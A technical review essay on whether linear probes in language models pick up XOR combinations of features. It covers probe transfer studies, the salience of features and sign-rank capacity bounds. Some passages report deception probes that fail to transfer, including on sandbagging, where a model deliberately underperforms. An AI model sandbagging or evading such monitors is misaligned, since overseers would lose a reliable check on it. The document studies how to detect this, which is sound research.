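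Mathematically, Shah is right. When b is always false, the correlation between a and a⊕b is exactly 1, and the labels can't distinguish perfectly correlated features. But Marks's distinction matters when checking a dataset. A researcher can think of "mentions China" in advance and count how often it occurs in true statements. The same check on b reveals nothing because b is constant, and few people would think to check a⊕b.

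Shah and Marks disagreed less about the practical risk. Shah thought the strong form of RAX, in which XORs are as salient as basic features, was clearly false, and he expected the stranger XOR directions not to be very salient. Marks agreed that such XORs would mostly not matter if they were not very salient, but noted that an XOR had misled CCS in the DeepMind experiments. The remaining question was largely how large γ is relative to α, and Marks's principal components were the only measurement of this in the discussion.

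### What the training data would have to vary

To rule out a⊕b, the training set needs texts with both values of b, in the same proportions whether a is true or false. If a is true in half of the texts and b is true in a share q of them, the correlation between a and a⊕b is 1 − 2q. This correlation is 1 when b is never true, 0.8 when b is true in 10% of the texts, and 0 when b is true in half.

Varying b in even a small share of the training texts can help considerably. In the worked model, when α and γ are both 2, the probe is at chance after b changes. Suppose b is instead true in 10% of the training texts, and the researcher fits the probe by linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions along which texts of the same class differ. The XOR direction now varies within each class, so accuracy where b is true rises from 50% to about 90%. With an even split it reaches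 97.7%, the same as if there were no interaction.

Twenty true-or-false features have 1,048,576 combinations, too many to write several texts for each. To keep XORs from correlating with a, however, the researcher only needs to decide the value of each feature in each text with a separate coin toss. The XOR of any group of features is then true half the time, and the XOR of that result with a is uncorrelated with a except by chance. In 10,000 texts, the typical chance correlation is about 0.01.

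Other Boolean functions are harder to control. The AND of all twenty features is true in about one text in a million, so in any realistic training set, the XOR of a with that AND is practically the same as a. A probe might then fail on just those rare texts. There are also far more of these functions, with 16 for two features, 256 for three and more than 4 billion for five. Marks's main worry was that researchers might manage to control for features such as "true according to Alice", which Shah considered a sensible thing for a model to track, but not for arbitrary Boolean functions of other features.

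Random assignment also requires the researcher to know the features and be able to set them freely. A researcher can put "Alice:" in front of a statement about a city, but cannot change the statement's topic from geography without replacing the statement. Nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model represents.

Some evidence suggests that a training set doesn't need to vary every feature to be useful. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes for deceptive text on Google's Gemma 3 models. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes scored above 0.96 on clean data but were fragile when the texts changed. After training on texts in several styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles not in the training set.

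If each new style had its own large interaction, training on other styles would not have helped this much. Either the interactions with different styles have a lot in common, or most of them are small. In both cases, a moderately varied dataset achieves much of the generalisation that, according to Marks's argument, would require a complete one.

### How well probes transfer in recent studies

Marks's argument is about a kind of test that neuroscientists call cross-condition generalisation performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of training a classifier to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes, then testing it on blue ones. Several studies from 2026 run similar tests on language models, with mixed results.

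In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement (true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the other four. The probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to please a user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as a lie.

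The labels in the second dataset have the form of an XOR. A statement meets the user's expectation if it is true and the prompt is ordinary, or if it is false and the prompt asks for dishonesty. On this dataset, the AUROC would be near 0 for a probe that tracked only truth and near 1 for one that tracked only expectations. A score of 0.55 is consistent with an equal mixture of the two, as in Marks's argument, but also with a direction unrelated to either. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on the ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it tended to rank them the wrong way round. Whether a statement meets the user's expectation is useful for a chat model to track, so this result does not test whether models represent arbitrary XORs.

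Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each of them. So a single direction works for all the datasets, but the narrow probes had failed to find it. They could also predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from its similarity to a probe trained on the target data, if they weighted each direction by how much the test activations varied along it. Without this weighting, R² fell to 0.56. This supports the general idea behind Shah's reply, that differences between probes along low-variance directions hardly affect their scores.

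Deception probes can also miss information that the activations contain. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other data had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tasks and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on each target, using only the first 100 principal components, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations held the information on all three tasks, but the original probes had learned a direction that did not carry over. A direction that mixed in XORs would produce this pattern, and so would one that relied on an ordinary spurious correlation in the training data.

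Ordinary differences between datasets explain some other results better than XOR directions do. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to grade the proficiency of language learners from their essays. The probes' average agreement with human grades, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 on essays from collections seen in training to 0.379 on a collection left out of training. They attribute this to differences in topic, language, task and grading method. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length also fell, from about 0.45 to 0.34. The baseline does not use the model's activations, so XORs inside the model cannot explain its decline.

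*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that, for medical questions, changing the register left the truth direction largely intact. Changing the corpus damaged it much more, even between two sets of exam questions. Register has little to do with truth, so the strong version of Marks's argument predicts that probes would fail to generalise across registers, which did not happen. The effect of changing the corpus is harder to interpret because two corpora differ in many ways at once.

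In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) come closest to measuring an XOR's effect on transfer. They trained truth probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller Meta model with 32 layers, and tested them on negated statements. The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. Probes in the middle layers transferred well.

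They then compared a general truth direction with a second direction, which separates true from false plain statements but gives the opposite result for negated ones. This second direction captures the interaction between truth and negation, making it the counterpart of v_x. At layer 7 it accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, against about 10% for the general direction. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more.

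If we use these shares in place of γ² and α², the worked model predicts reversed scores at layer 7, chance at layer 12 and good transfer in later layers. This matches the data only roughly, because the two directions need not be at right angles and the noise probably differs between them. Poulis and colleagues also did not remove the second direction to see whether transfer recovered. Since this XOR corresponds to whether the city really is in the country, its prominence doesn't show how prominent XORs without a meaning are.

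None of these studies tests whether the XOR of a label with an unrelated feature causes a probe to fail. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a method that could help test this. It divides eight conditions into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and measures how well a linear classifier decodes each division and generalises to conditions left out of training. If the eight conditions are the combinations of three true-or-false features, the 35 divisions include every XOR of those features.

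A more direct test would be to train one probe for a on texts where b is false and another on texts where b is true. In the worked model, their directions are α·v_a − γ·v_x and α·v_a + γ·v_x, so subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives the XOR's contribution to the first probe. The researcher could remove that contribution and retest the probe on new texts where b is true. If XOR directions cause the failure, the probe should regain most of its lost accuracy.

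## Why simple features vary more than XORs in the activations

How much an XOR direction harms a probe depends on how salient it is relative to the feature the researcher wants to detect. Marks and Shah both expected XORs to be less salient than the features they combine, as they were in the city data, but Marks said it wasn't obvious why they would be.

### What Shah and Marks proposed

Shah distinguished basic features, which a model needs in their own right, from derived features, which are Boolean combinations of basic ones. He gave two reasons why derived features might vary less, and thought both probably apply to some extent.

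If XORs are by-products of other computation, they may get weaker as they combine more features. Shah called this the decay postulate. It implies that an XOR of two features is weaker than either feature but stronger than an XOR of three. He found the postulate natural but did not derive it from an account of how the by-products arise.

If XORs exist because they are useful, their strength may depend on how useful they are. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so discourages large activations along a direction. Training would then give larger activations to the features that most improve the model's predictions, and Shah thought that derived features usually help less. He added that derived features might overlap with more of the other features, which would cause more interference.

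Marks objected that has_true⊕has_banana seems to have no use, yet a probe can decode it. Perhaps the model has learned a general procedure for computing many XORs, useful or not. But something would then have to stop the procedure from computing XORs of XORs, and to make some results more salient than others. Marks considered whether models record which features are basic and scale down the rest. If so, researchers might be able to find that record and use it to list a model's basic features. He doubted that they do, because it seemed too tidy for a real language model. Shah replied that no separate record is necessary, since the weights that compute basic features could be larger. Marks was willing to call that a form of tracking which features are basic, so their disagreement was mostly about whether the mechanism was surprising.

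Logic alone does not determine which features are basic. If c = a⊕b, then a = b⊕c and b = a⊕c, so each feature is the XOR of the other two. For the city statements, whether the city is in the country is the XOR of truth and negation, but truth is also the XOR of negation and whether the city is in the country. Explaining why some features are more salient than others therefore requires something besides logical form, such as how easy a feature is to compute.

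### Decay in networks with random weights

Very wide networks with random weights obey a version of the decay postulate. Suppose that a network has d independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Apart from its sign, the XOR of a set S of inputs is then their product, φ_S. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) uses the fact that these products are the eigenfunctions of any rotation-invariant kernel on such inputs. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, here by the dot product of their activations. In a very wide random network this similarity depends only on the angle between the inputs, and it has the form

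K(x, y) = Σ μ_|S| φ_S(x) φ_S(y), summed over all sets S,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The coefficient μ_|S| is the variance that φ_S contributes to the activations, which is its salience. All XORs of two inputs are therefore equally salient, as are all XORs of three.

*A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) proves that salience cannot rise when the number of inputs increases by two, so μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ … and μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ μ₆ ≥ …. The theorem does not compare μ₁ with μ₂, the comparison that matters for a and a⊕b.

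We can calculate both for a single very wide layer of ReLU units with random weights and no constant terms. Each unit outputs its weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Up to a common scale, μ₁ = 1/(2d) and μ₂ ≈ 1/(πd²). With d = 32 inputs, each input has about 50 times the variance of each two-way XOR, which has about 900 times the variance of each four-way XOR. Three-way XORs have no variance in this layer, so variance doesn't fall steadily as XORs include more inputs.

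This supports Shah's postulate as a default, but it doesn't give the rate of decay in a trained model. XORs were much easier to decode in LLaMA-2-13B than in a copy whose weights Marks had shuffled, so training can strengthen them considerably.

### An easy feature and a hard one, both learned

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied what happens in trained networks when two features are equally useful but not equally easy to compute. They trained MLPs with four hidden layers on lists of 32 true-or-false inputs (their appendix gives 64), most of which were noise. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature was the parity of four other inputs,

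(W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

which is their four-way XOR. The two features were statistically independent, and each had its own output unit. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the parity much more slowly, but it eventually got both right on all the test inputs.

They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. This works in the opposite direction to a probe, because a linear regression predicts the activations from the feature. If φ(I) is the activation for input I with the overall average subtracted, and f(I) is the feature's value, the share of variance explained is

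R² = 1 − (average of ‖W_f f(I) − φ(I)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(I)‖²).

The researchers fit the regression weights W_f on one set of inputs and compute R² on another.

The figures in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) show that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the parity only around 5%. For features that are true half the time, a tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature shifts the activation about 3.2 times as far as the parity does. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the parity.

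The easy feature also dominated the first two principal components, and the parity appeared only on the third. Each additional easy feature moved the parity one component later, so with four easy features it appeared on the sixth. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one, as we would expect from the worked model of a probe.

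Each feature determined one output, so the parity was as useful to the network as the easy feature. Features can therefore differ in salience without differing in usefulness, although differences in usefulness may add to the effect in language models. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which studies why models fail to carry facts from one language to another, hypothesises that a model represents the language of a text more strongly if the language is informative about the answer and easy to recognise. An arbitrary XOR is neither informative nor easy to compute, so we cannot tell from weak XORs alone which factor is responsible.

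### Learning order and the different ways to compute an XOR

One possible cause of the gap is that networks learn easy features first. The easy feature was already decodable with at least 98% accuracy in an untrained network. To test the effect of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the parity alone until they learned it, then added the easy feature. The parity explained more variance at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller than in networks that had not learned the parity first, but it remained.

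Another possible cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. The textbook method for XOR uses one hidden unit for "X and not Y" and another for "Y and not X", but a network can also use one unit for OR and another for AND.

| X | Y | Units for OR and AND | Units for "X and not Y" and "Y and not X" | X⊕Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | false |
| true | false | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | true |
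| false | true | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | true |
| true | true | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | false |

An output unit can read the XOR linearly from either pair, by subtracting AND from OR or by adding the other two units. But the OR and AND units have the same values for "only X" as for "only Y", and the other pair has the same values for "both" as for "neither". Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so neither can be computed from the other.

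The table also shows why an XOR has less variance than one might expect. If the four rows are equally common, X, Y and their XOR each explain a third of the total variance of either pair of units, whereas all the variance of a unit that copies an input comes from that input. In a larger layer, a network can mix several methods, which spreads the variance from the computation over more dimensions.

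Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from all 16 combinations of the four parity inputs, instead of from the parity alone, to account for every method of computing the parity. When the network had learned both features together, the gap was still large. When it had learned the parity first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the parity inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. Learning order and the variety of methods therefore together explain most of the gap, but neither does so alone.

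This broader measure includes variance due to W, X, Y or Z individually, which does not help a probe predict the parity. The parity itself explained less variance than the easy feature, even in the networks that had learned the parity first.

### Transformers and cases where the bias reverses

Lampinen and colleagues also trained small transformers to classify parts of letter sequences. Some features required an exact match with certain letters, some required all but one of the letters to match, and the hardest was parity, whether the number of matches was odd or even. In the last layer of the decoder, which produces the answers, features generally explained more variance if they were simpler or came earlier in the output. In the encoder, which reads the input, no feature explained much variance. More complex features explained less there too, but features that depended on more letters tended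 to explain more.

The pattern was less simple for more language-like tasks. In a task with nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance in the last decoder layer, but the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder. In a task with English sentences, sentence structure dominated the encoder, while the identities of the nouns dominated the last decoder layer. Features with only two values, such as singular or plural, explained less there. Marks measured salience at layer 14 of a 40-layer model that has no separate encoder, so neither set of results corresponds closely to his.

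Features that were true in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were true in half, even though the networks learned them all perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because rarer features receive fewer updates in training. But part of the difference would arise even if both kinds of feature shifted the activation by the same amount. For a shift of one unit, a feature that is true 10% of the time contributes 0.09 to the variance, while one that is true half the time contributes 0.25.

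Many MLPs trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up with a slight bias towards the hard feature instead. This happened with Adam and several other optimisers, but not with plain gradient descent, and only once training had converged. Earlier in training, the easy feature still dominated. The small transformers kept their usual biases even with dropout. Lampinen and colleagues expect standard training to resemble the earlier stages, because training on complex tasks usually stops before full convergence.

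Image models also produced exceptions. Colour was the easiest feature to learn and explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have residual connections. Adding two irrelevant objects to each image, with two-way labels, shifted the ResNets' bias back towards colour and texture. Whether two objects share a property is a closer parallel to XOR, because it depends on both objects together. In both kinds of network, these comparisons explained less variance than basic properties at the final pooling layer, but the difference had almost vanished by the last hidden layer.

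### Low variance does not mean low importance

The parity explained only about 5% of the variance, but the network used it. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, then added multiples of that difference to the activations or subtracted them. Using the parity's difference, they could reverse the network's answer about the parity for every test input without changing its answers about the easy feature. Reversing the answers about the parity also took a smaller change than reversing those about the easy feature, because the parity's two averages were closer together.

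Based on these experiments, *Representation biases* warns researchers in both neuroscience and machine learning against treating the variance a signal explains as a measure of its importance, as many methods do. When researchers compare networks by how similar their activations are, a network that computes both features looks much like one that computes only the easy feature. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, is an extreme example of how computation can be hidden from an observer. The computer uses the information at every step, but no one without the key can read it from the encrypted values. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues still consider activation analysis useful, since the dominant features did affect the networks' answers, but it may miss other features that matter just as much.

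In language models, the directions with the most variance can also have little effect on predictions. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final-layer activations. Changing the activation along the eight directions with the most variance shifted the model's predictions by 0.12 nats, a unit for the difference between probability distributions. Changes of the same size shifted them by 0.56 nats along random directions and by 6.0 nats along the eight most influential directions. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, however, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that affected predictions most.

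*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a single-author study from an AI compression company, reports a similar result for GPT-2. Keeping only the eight directions with about 95% of the variance in the middle layers raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441. The discarded directions mattered, but neither study examined whether any of them represent XORs. We therefore can't tell from an XOR's low salience whether the model uses it.

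### Arbitrary XORs and the choice of dataset

The tenfold gap in the parity experiments is not an estimate of the gap in a language model, because the experiments differ from Marks's in two ways. The networks were trained to output the parity, but language models aren't trained to output has_alice⊕has_not, so training may give such an XOR even less variance than the parity had. The hard feature was also a four-way XOR of inputs unrelated to the easy feature, while the puzzle about probes compares a with a⊕b.

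The toy network in *Compressed Computation* is a closer parallel, because it was trained to compute ANDs and the XOR was a by-product. Reading that XOR required larger weights, which fits the idea that by-products are less salient, but this evidence comes from a single small network.

How salient a feature appears also depends on the texts used to measure it. One commenter suggested that models compute XORs mainly among their most salient features, and that truth might be among the top 50 for a sentence like "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar". Marks doubted this. He argued that truth stands out in the city data because little else varies there, and that its salience should be judged across all the text the model processes. He guessed that more basic properties would rank higher, such as whether the sentence is finished, is in English or ends with the name of a country. The commenter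 replied that falsehood alone might be salient even if truth is not. They did not settle the question, but Marks said he would accept the claim if 50 were replaced with a number not much larger.

Balanced datasets make interactions look especially salient. Suppose feature a shifts the activation by a vector u, and a and b together add an interaction term δ of the same length, at right angles to u. If each feature is independently true in half of the texts, the variance along u is 1.3 times the variance along δ. If each is true in 1% of the texts, the interaction appears in one text in 10,000, and the variance along u is 99 times as large. The activation for each combination of features is the same in both cases. Marks's data was balanced, so the features' rarity in that data cannot explain why the XOR varied less than has_alice and has_not, but their rarity in the model's training data still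 might.

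## How many XORs a model could hold

Marks also found RAX hard to believe because of the number of XORs it implies. Under the strongest version of the claim, a model that linearly represents a, b and c also linearly represents a⊕b. Applying the claim again, to a⊕b and c, adds a⊕b⊕c. Repeating this gives an XOR for every group of features. Counting single features and the empty group, n features form 2^n groups, so a model that seemed to represent n features would represent about 2^n. For 1,000 features, there are n(n − 1)/2 = 499,500 pairwise XORs but about 10^301 XORs of all sizes.

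The number of XORs would grow quickly even if each round of XORs took a whole layer. Each round can double the number of features in the largest XORs, so five layers would be enough for XORs of 32 features, and ten for XORs of 1,024.

Marks saw two ways to resist this conclusion. XORs might take up no extra capacity, just as the AND of two features on the square takes up none. Or models might represent XORs of pairs of features but not of larger groups. Shah thought the second was more likely, partly because of his decay postulate and partly because XORs of more features should be less useful.

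Superposition lets a model represent more features than it has dimensions, and a single direction can serve several features with different thresholds, as it does for AND and OR. The number of XORs alone therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't represent them all. Showing that would require a proof that no arrangement of the activations makes all the XORs readable by linear probes.

### The proof that they cannot all fit

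In the comments, one reader restated this as a problem in pure mathematics. If n features occur in all 2^n combinations, and each combination is assigned a point in d-dimensional space, can the points be chosen so that the XOR of every group of features is linearly separable? Another reader proved that this requires at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions.

The proof starts from a matrix with a row for each combination of feature values and a column for each group. An entry is −1 if the group's XOR is true for that combination and +1 if it is false. For two features, the matrix is as follows.

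| a | b | Empty group | a | b | a⊕b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| true | false | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| false | true | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| true | true | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

This is a Hadamard matrix, which means all its entries are +1 or −1 and any two columns agree in exactly half of the rows. Two columns disagree in the rows where the XOR of their XORs is true. That is itself an XOR of independent features, so it is true in half of the rows.

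Suppose each column has a perfect linear probe with weights w and threshold t. We can replace each entry of the matrix with the probe's score, w·h − t, choosing the direction of w so that the signs match. Each score is the dot product of two lists of d + 1 numbers, the activation h with a 1 appended and the weights w with −t appended. The rank of the new matrix, which is the number of dimensions its rows span, is therefore at most d + 1. The sign-rank of a matrix is the lowest rank of any matrix with the same pattern of signs, so the sign-rank of the Hadamard matrix is also at most d + 1.

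Forster published a lower bound on sign-rank in 2002, in a paper on how much two parties must communicate to compute a function together. Razborov and Sherstov (2008), in *The Sign-Rank of AC0*, state it in a form that also covers rectangular matrices:

sign-rank(A) ≥ √(rows × columns) / ‖A‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The columns of the Hadamard matrix are at right angles and each has length 2^(n/2), so the matrix lengthens every vector by exactly that factor. It has 2^n rows and 2^n columns, which gives

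d + 1 ≥ 2^n / 2^(n/2) = 2^(n/2).

An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 entries, so the limit is 24 features, since 2^12 is 4,096 and 2^12.5 is about 5,793. The strongest version of RAX is therefore false for any model of this width that represents 25 or more features that can occur in every combination.

The theorem does not show that 24 features are possible, but a direct construction works for 15. As an earlier example showed, four points in a plane can make a, b and a⊕b all linearly separable. The construction represents each of seven pairs of features by a list containing the coordinates of such a point and a constant, (x, y, 1), and represents the remaining feature by the list (x, 1). The activation contains every product of one entry from each list, which makes 3^7 × 2 = 4,374 entries. The product of the scores from one probe on each list is a linear function of this activation, and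 its sign gives the XOR.

### Why extra dimensions do not solve the problem

Hardt and Vijayaraghavan, in *Mathematical Methods in Theoretical CS Lecture 6*, give a short proof of Forster's theorem that also explains why so many XORs are hard to read. Suppose some arrangement of k-dimensional vectors, one for each row and one for each column, produces the right signs. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 leaves the signs unchanged and puts every score between −1 and 1. By Forster's main lemma, a linear transformation can spread the row vectors evenly over all directions, with a matching change to the column vectors that preserves the signs. The average squared score is then exactly 1/k. Since no score is larger than 1 in size, the average size is at least 1/k.

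But the scores also have the same signs as the matrix, so their average size is at most ‖A‖/√(rows × columns), which is 2^(−n/2) for the Hadamard matrix. Hence 1/k ≤ 2^(−n/2), which is Forster's bound.

The limit on the average score holds in any number of dimensions. If probes read all the XORs of 10 features correctly, the scores average at most 1/32 of the largest possible value, and for 20 features at most 1/1,024. Scores this small are enough for a mathematical proof, but a real model's activations also vary for other reasons, and this variation can easily change a small score's sign.

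This partly answers Marks's question about what would stop a model from computing XORs of XORs. The more XORs a model represents, the weaker they have to be on average, even if the model has no record of which features are basic. The bound does not determine which XORs weaken, so it does not prove the decay postulate.

### Pairs are a different matter

Marks's experiments only concerned XORs of two features. To apply Forster's bound to these, keep all 2^n rows of the matrix but only the n(n − 1)/2 columns for pairs. The columns are still at right angles and just as long, so the spectral norm is still 2^(n/2), and the bound becomes

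d + 1 ≥ √(n(n − 1)/2) ≈ n/√2.

With 5,120 dimensions, this allows up to 7,242 features, which have about 26 million pairwise XORs.

Reading the features themselves sets a stricter limit. If n features occur in all combinations, probes for them need at least n dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the probes' weights would be linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of their scores would be the same for every text. But one text's features would make every nonzero term in this sum positive, and another's would make every such term negative, so the sum couldn't be the same for both. The limit is therefore 5,120 features, and superposition can exceed it only because some combinations never occur.

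A model that gave each feature and each pairwise XOR its own dimension would have room for only 100 features, because 100 features and their 4,950 pairwise XORs take up 5,050 dimensions. For between 100 and 5,120 features, neither argument settles whether the pairwise XORs would fit. The arguments do show that the exponential count is not an objection to a version of RAX restricted to pairs.

### Missing combinations and imperfect probes

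The limit of 24 features assumes that every combination occurs and that every probe is perfect. If only R combinations occur, the same calculation for XORs of every size gives a bound of √R dimensions. This bound exceeds 5,121 only if R is more than about 26 million.

Fewer combinations occur when features are rare, but the bound can still be large. Suppose a model represents 1,000 features and no text has more than two of them. That allows 500,501 combinations, and the bound is 707 dimensions. If texts can have up to three of the features, there are about 167 million combinations, and the bound rises to 12,910. An experiment on a few thousand texts includes far fewer combinations, so decoding every XOR in it would not contradict the theorem.

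Allowing errors makes more difference. Razborov and Sherstov also derive a bound for matrices in which some of the signs are wrong. If the probes are wrong in a share ε of all entries, it becomes

d + 1 ≥ 1 / (2^(−n/2) + 2ε).

With an error rate of 1%, this bound is less than 50 dimensions, however many features there are. An earlier bound by Forster and Simon gives less than 5. The newer bound would exceed 5,121 only if the error rate were below about 1 in 10,000, which is too low to establish with Marks's test set of about 600 statements. Forster's argument therefore rules out perfect probes for every XOR but hardly restricts probes that are right 99% of the time.

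A weak lower bound does not prove that a few dimensions are enough, but *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives a case where allowing errors greatly reduces the number needed. It uses approximate sign-rank, which fixes the points in advance but lets each probe be wrong in a share ε of cases and lets the choice of probe depend on how often each case occurs. The functions are ANDs of two linear classifiers, each taking d numbers as input. Their exact sign-rank grows exponentially with d, but 2d + 1 dimensions are enough if a third of the answers may be wrong.

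We can see why by comparing three guesses for the AND: the first classifier's output, the second classifier's output, and "always false". The first guess is wrong only when the first classifier outputs true and the second outputs false. The second guess is wrong only in the opposite case, and "always false" is wrong only when both classifiers output true. No two guesses are wrong on the same input, so at least one of them is wrong at most a third of the time.

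By the same reasoning, the 75% baseline for XOR probes also holds for unbalanced data. A linear probe can classify any three of the four corners of the square correctly, and the least common corner makes up at most 25% of the data, so some probe is right at least 75% of the time. A model needs no extra dimensions for probes to reach this accuracy on the pairwise XORs of features with independent directions.

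Known constructions for XORs of every size with a fixed error rate need far fewer than 2^(n/2) dimensions when n is large, but the number of dimensions still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

### Storing features and reading them

Language models deal with rare features and imperfect probes all the time, so a better estimate of their capacity should allow for both. Garg and colleagues do this by assuming that each text has at most k of m possible features. Feature i has a value z_i and adds z_i times a fixed vector a_i to the activation, so the activation is

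h = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + … + z_m a_m.

This is linear storage. Linear reading also requires a vector b_i for each feature such that b_i·h is within ε of z_i for every possible set of k features.

If any method of recovering the features is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, according to classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. With linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to k² log m is enough for fixed ε, and that it can't be much lower, since the requirement grows at least in proportion to

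(k² / log k) · log(m/k).

They prove the same lower bound for true-or-false features and probes that only need to put each score on the correct side of a threshold. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but linear reading is much more sensitive to how many features a text has at once.

The k² comes from interference, because a probe for one feature also responds slightly to every other feature in the text. In the worst case, all these responses have the same sign, so each must be smaller than ε/k to keep their total below ε. Vectors whose entries are randomly +1/√d or −1/√d usually have dot products of around 1/√d, so keeping them all below ε/k requires d to grow with k²/ε².

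For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so the probe fails on a text that has k of those same-sign features and no others.

The random construction guarantees that true-or-false features can be read with a threshold of 1/2 if d is greater than 16k² ln m. With 5,120 dimensions, this allows about 360,000 features if a text has at most five of them. If a text can have ten, the guarantee covers only about 24 features, far fewer than the 5,120 that could each have their own dimension. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a model could store many more features if occasional errors are acceptable.

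### Counting XORs as extra features

Adding XORs increases k² log m mainly by raising k, the number of features true at once. Adding all pairwise XORs to 1,000 features increases m, the total number of features, to 500,500, but log m less than doubles. If k of n features are true, so are k(n − k) of their pairwise XORs, because each true feature forms a true XOR with each false one. With ten true features out of 1,000, 9,900 XORs are true. Including them raises k from 10 to 9,910, so k² grows nearly a million times, and the construction would need more dimensions than there are XORs.

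The XORs don't have to be stored separately, however. If a and b are 1 when true and 0 when false, then

a⊕b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

A model that stores every feature and every pairwise AND therefore has every pairwise XOR in linearly readable form. The ANDs are sparse, unlike the XORs. If ten features are true, only 45 pairwise ANDs are true, so k rises from 10 to 55 and k² grows about 30 times, compared with nearly a million times for the XORs. The XOR probe adds the readings of the two features and subtracts twice the reading of their AND, so if each reading is off by up to ε, the result can be off by up to 4ε.

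In the worst case, this would still require far more than 5,120 dimensions. But most of the interference from unrelated features usually cancels out. Suppose all 1,000 features and 499,500 ANDs have random directions in 5,120 dimensions, and ten features are true in each text. The interference in an XOR probe's score then has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the threshold is 0.5 from the correct score. The probe is right between 97% and 98% of the time, whether the XOR is true or false. Pairwise XORs of 1,000 features could therefore be decodable, though imperfectly, in a model as wide as LLaMA-2-13B. This calculation assumes that earlier layers have computed the ANDs, which would take nonlinear circuits that make many Boolean functions readable at once.

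Garg and colleagues' lower bound does not rule this out. It assumes that any set of up to k features can be true together, but the values of a and b determine their AND and XOR. Counting XORs as independent features therefore overstates the capacity they need.

Garg and colleagues also note that the next layer can apply only as many linear probes as it has neurons. So an activation could hold hundreds of thousands of readable XORs even if the next layer has too few neurons to read each one separately.

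## XORs as side effects of other computation

A linear probe can find the XOR of two features, a and b, only if some nonlinear step in the model has made them interact. This interaction can be a side effect of other computation, because attention, MLPs and the rescaling of activations are all nonlinear and any of them can make the effect of a depend on b. Marks and his commenters proposed three ways this could happen: random nonlinear layers, interference between features, and useful features that overlap with "a and b".

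### Random layers and redundant inputs

Even a single ReLU unit with random weights mixes the features it reads. If a and b are again +1 or −1, so that ab is the XOR apart from its sign, then for weights p and q,

ReLU(pa + qb) = ½(pa + qb) + ½ max(|p|, |q|) ± ½ min(|p|, |q|) ab,

with a plus sign if p and q have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. The last term is an XOR signal, and it vanishes only if one of the weights is zero.

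This signal becomes much weaker when the unit has many other inputs. If all the weights are equal and the number of inputs is even, a and b interact only when the other inputs cancel exactly. Otherwise, the total stays on one side of zero whatever a and b are, and the unit's output is linear in a and b. With ten independent inputs, the other eight cancel 27% of the time, but with 1,000, the other 998 cancel only 2.5% of the time.

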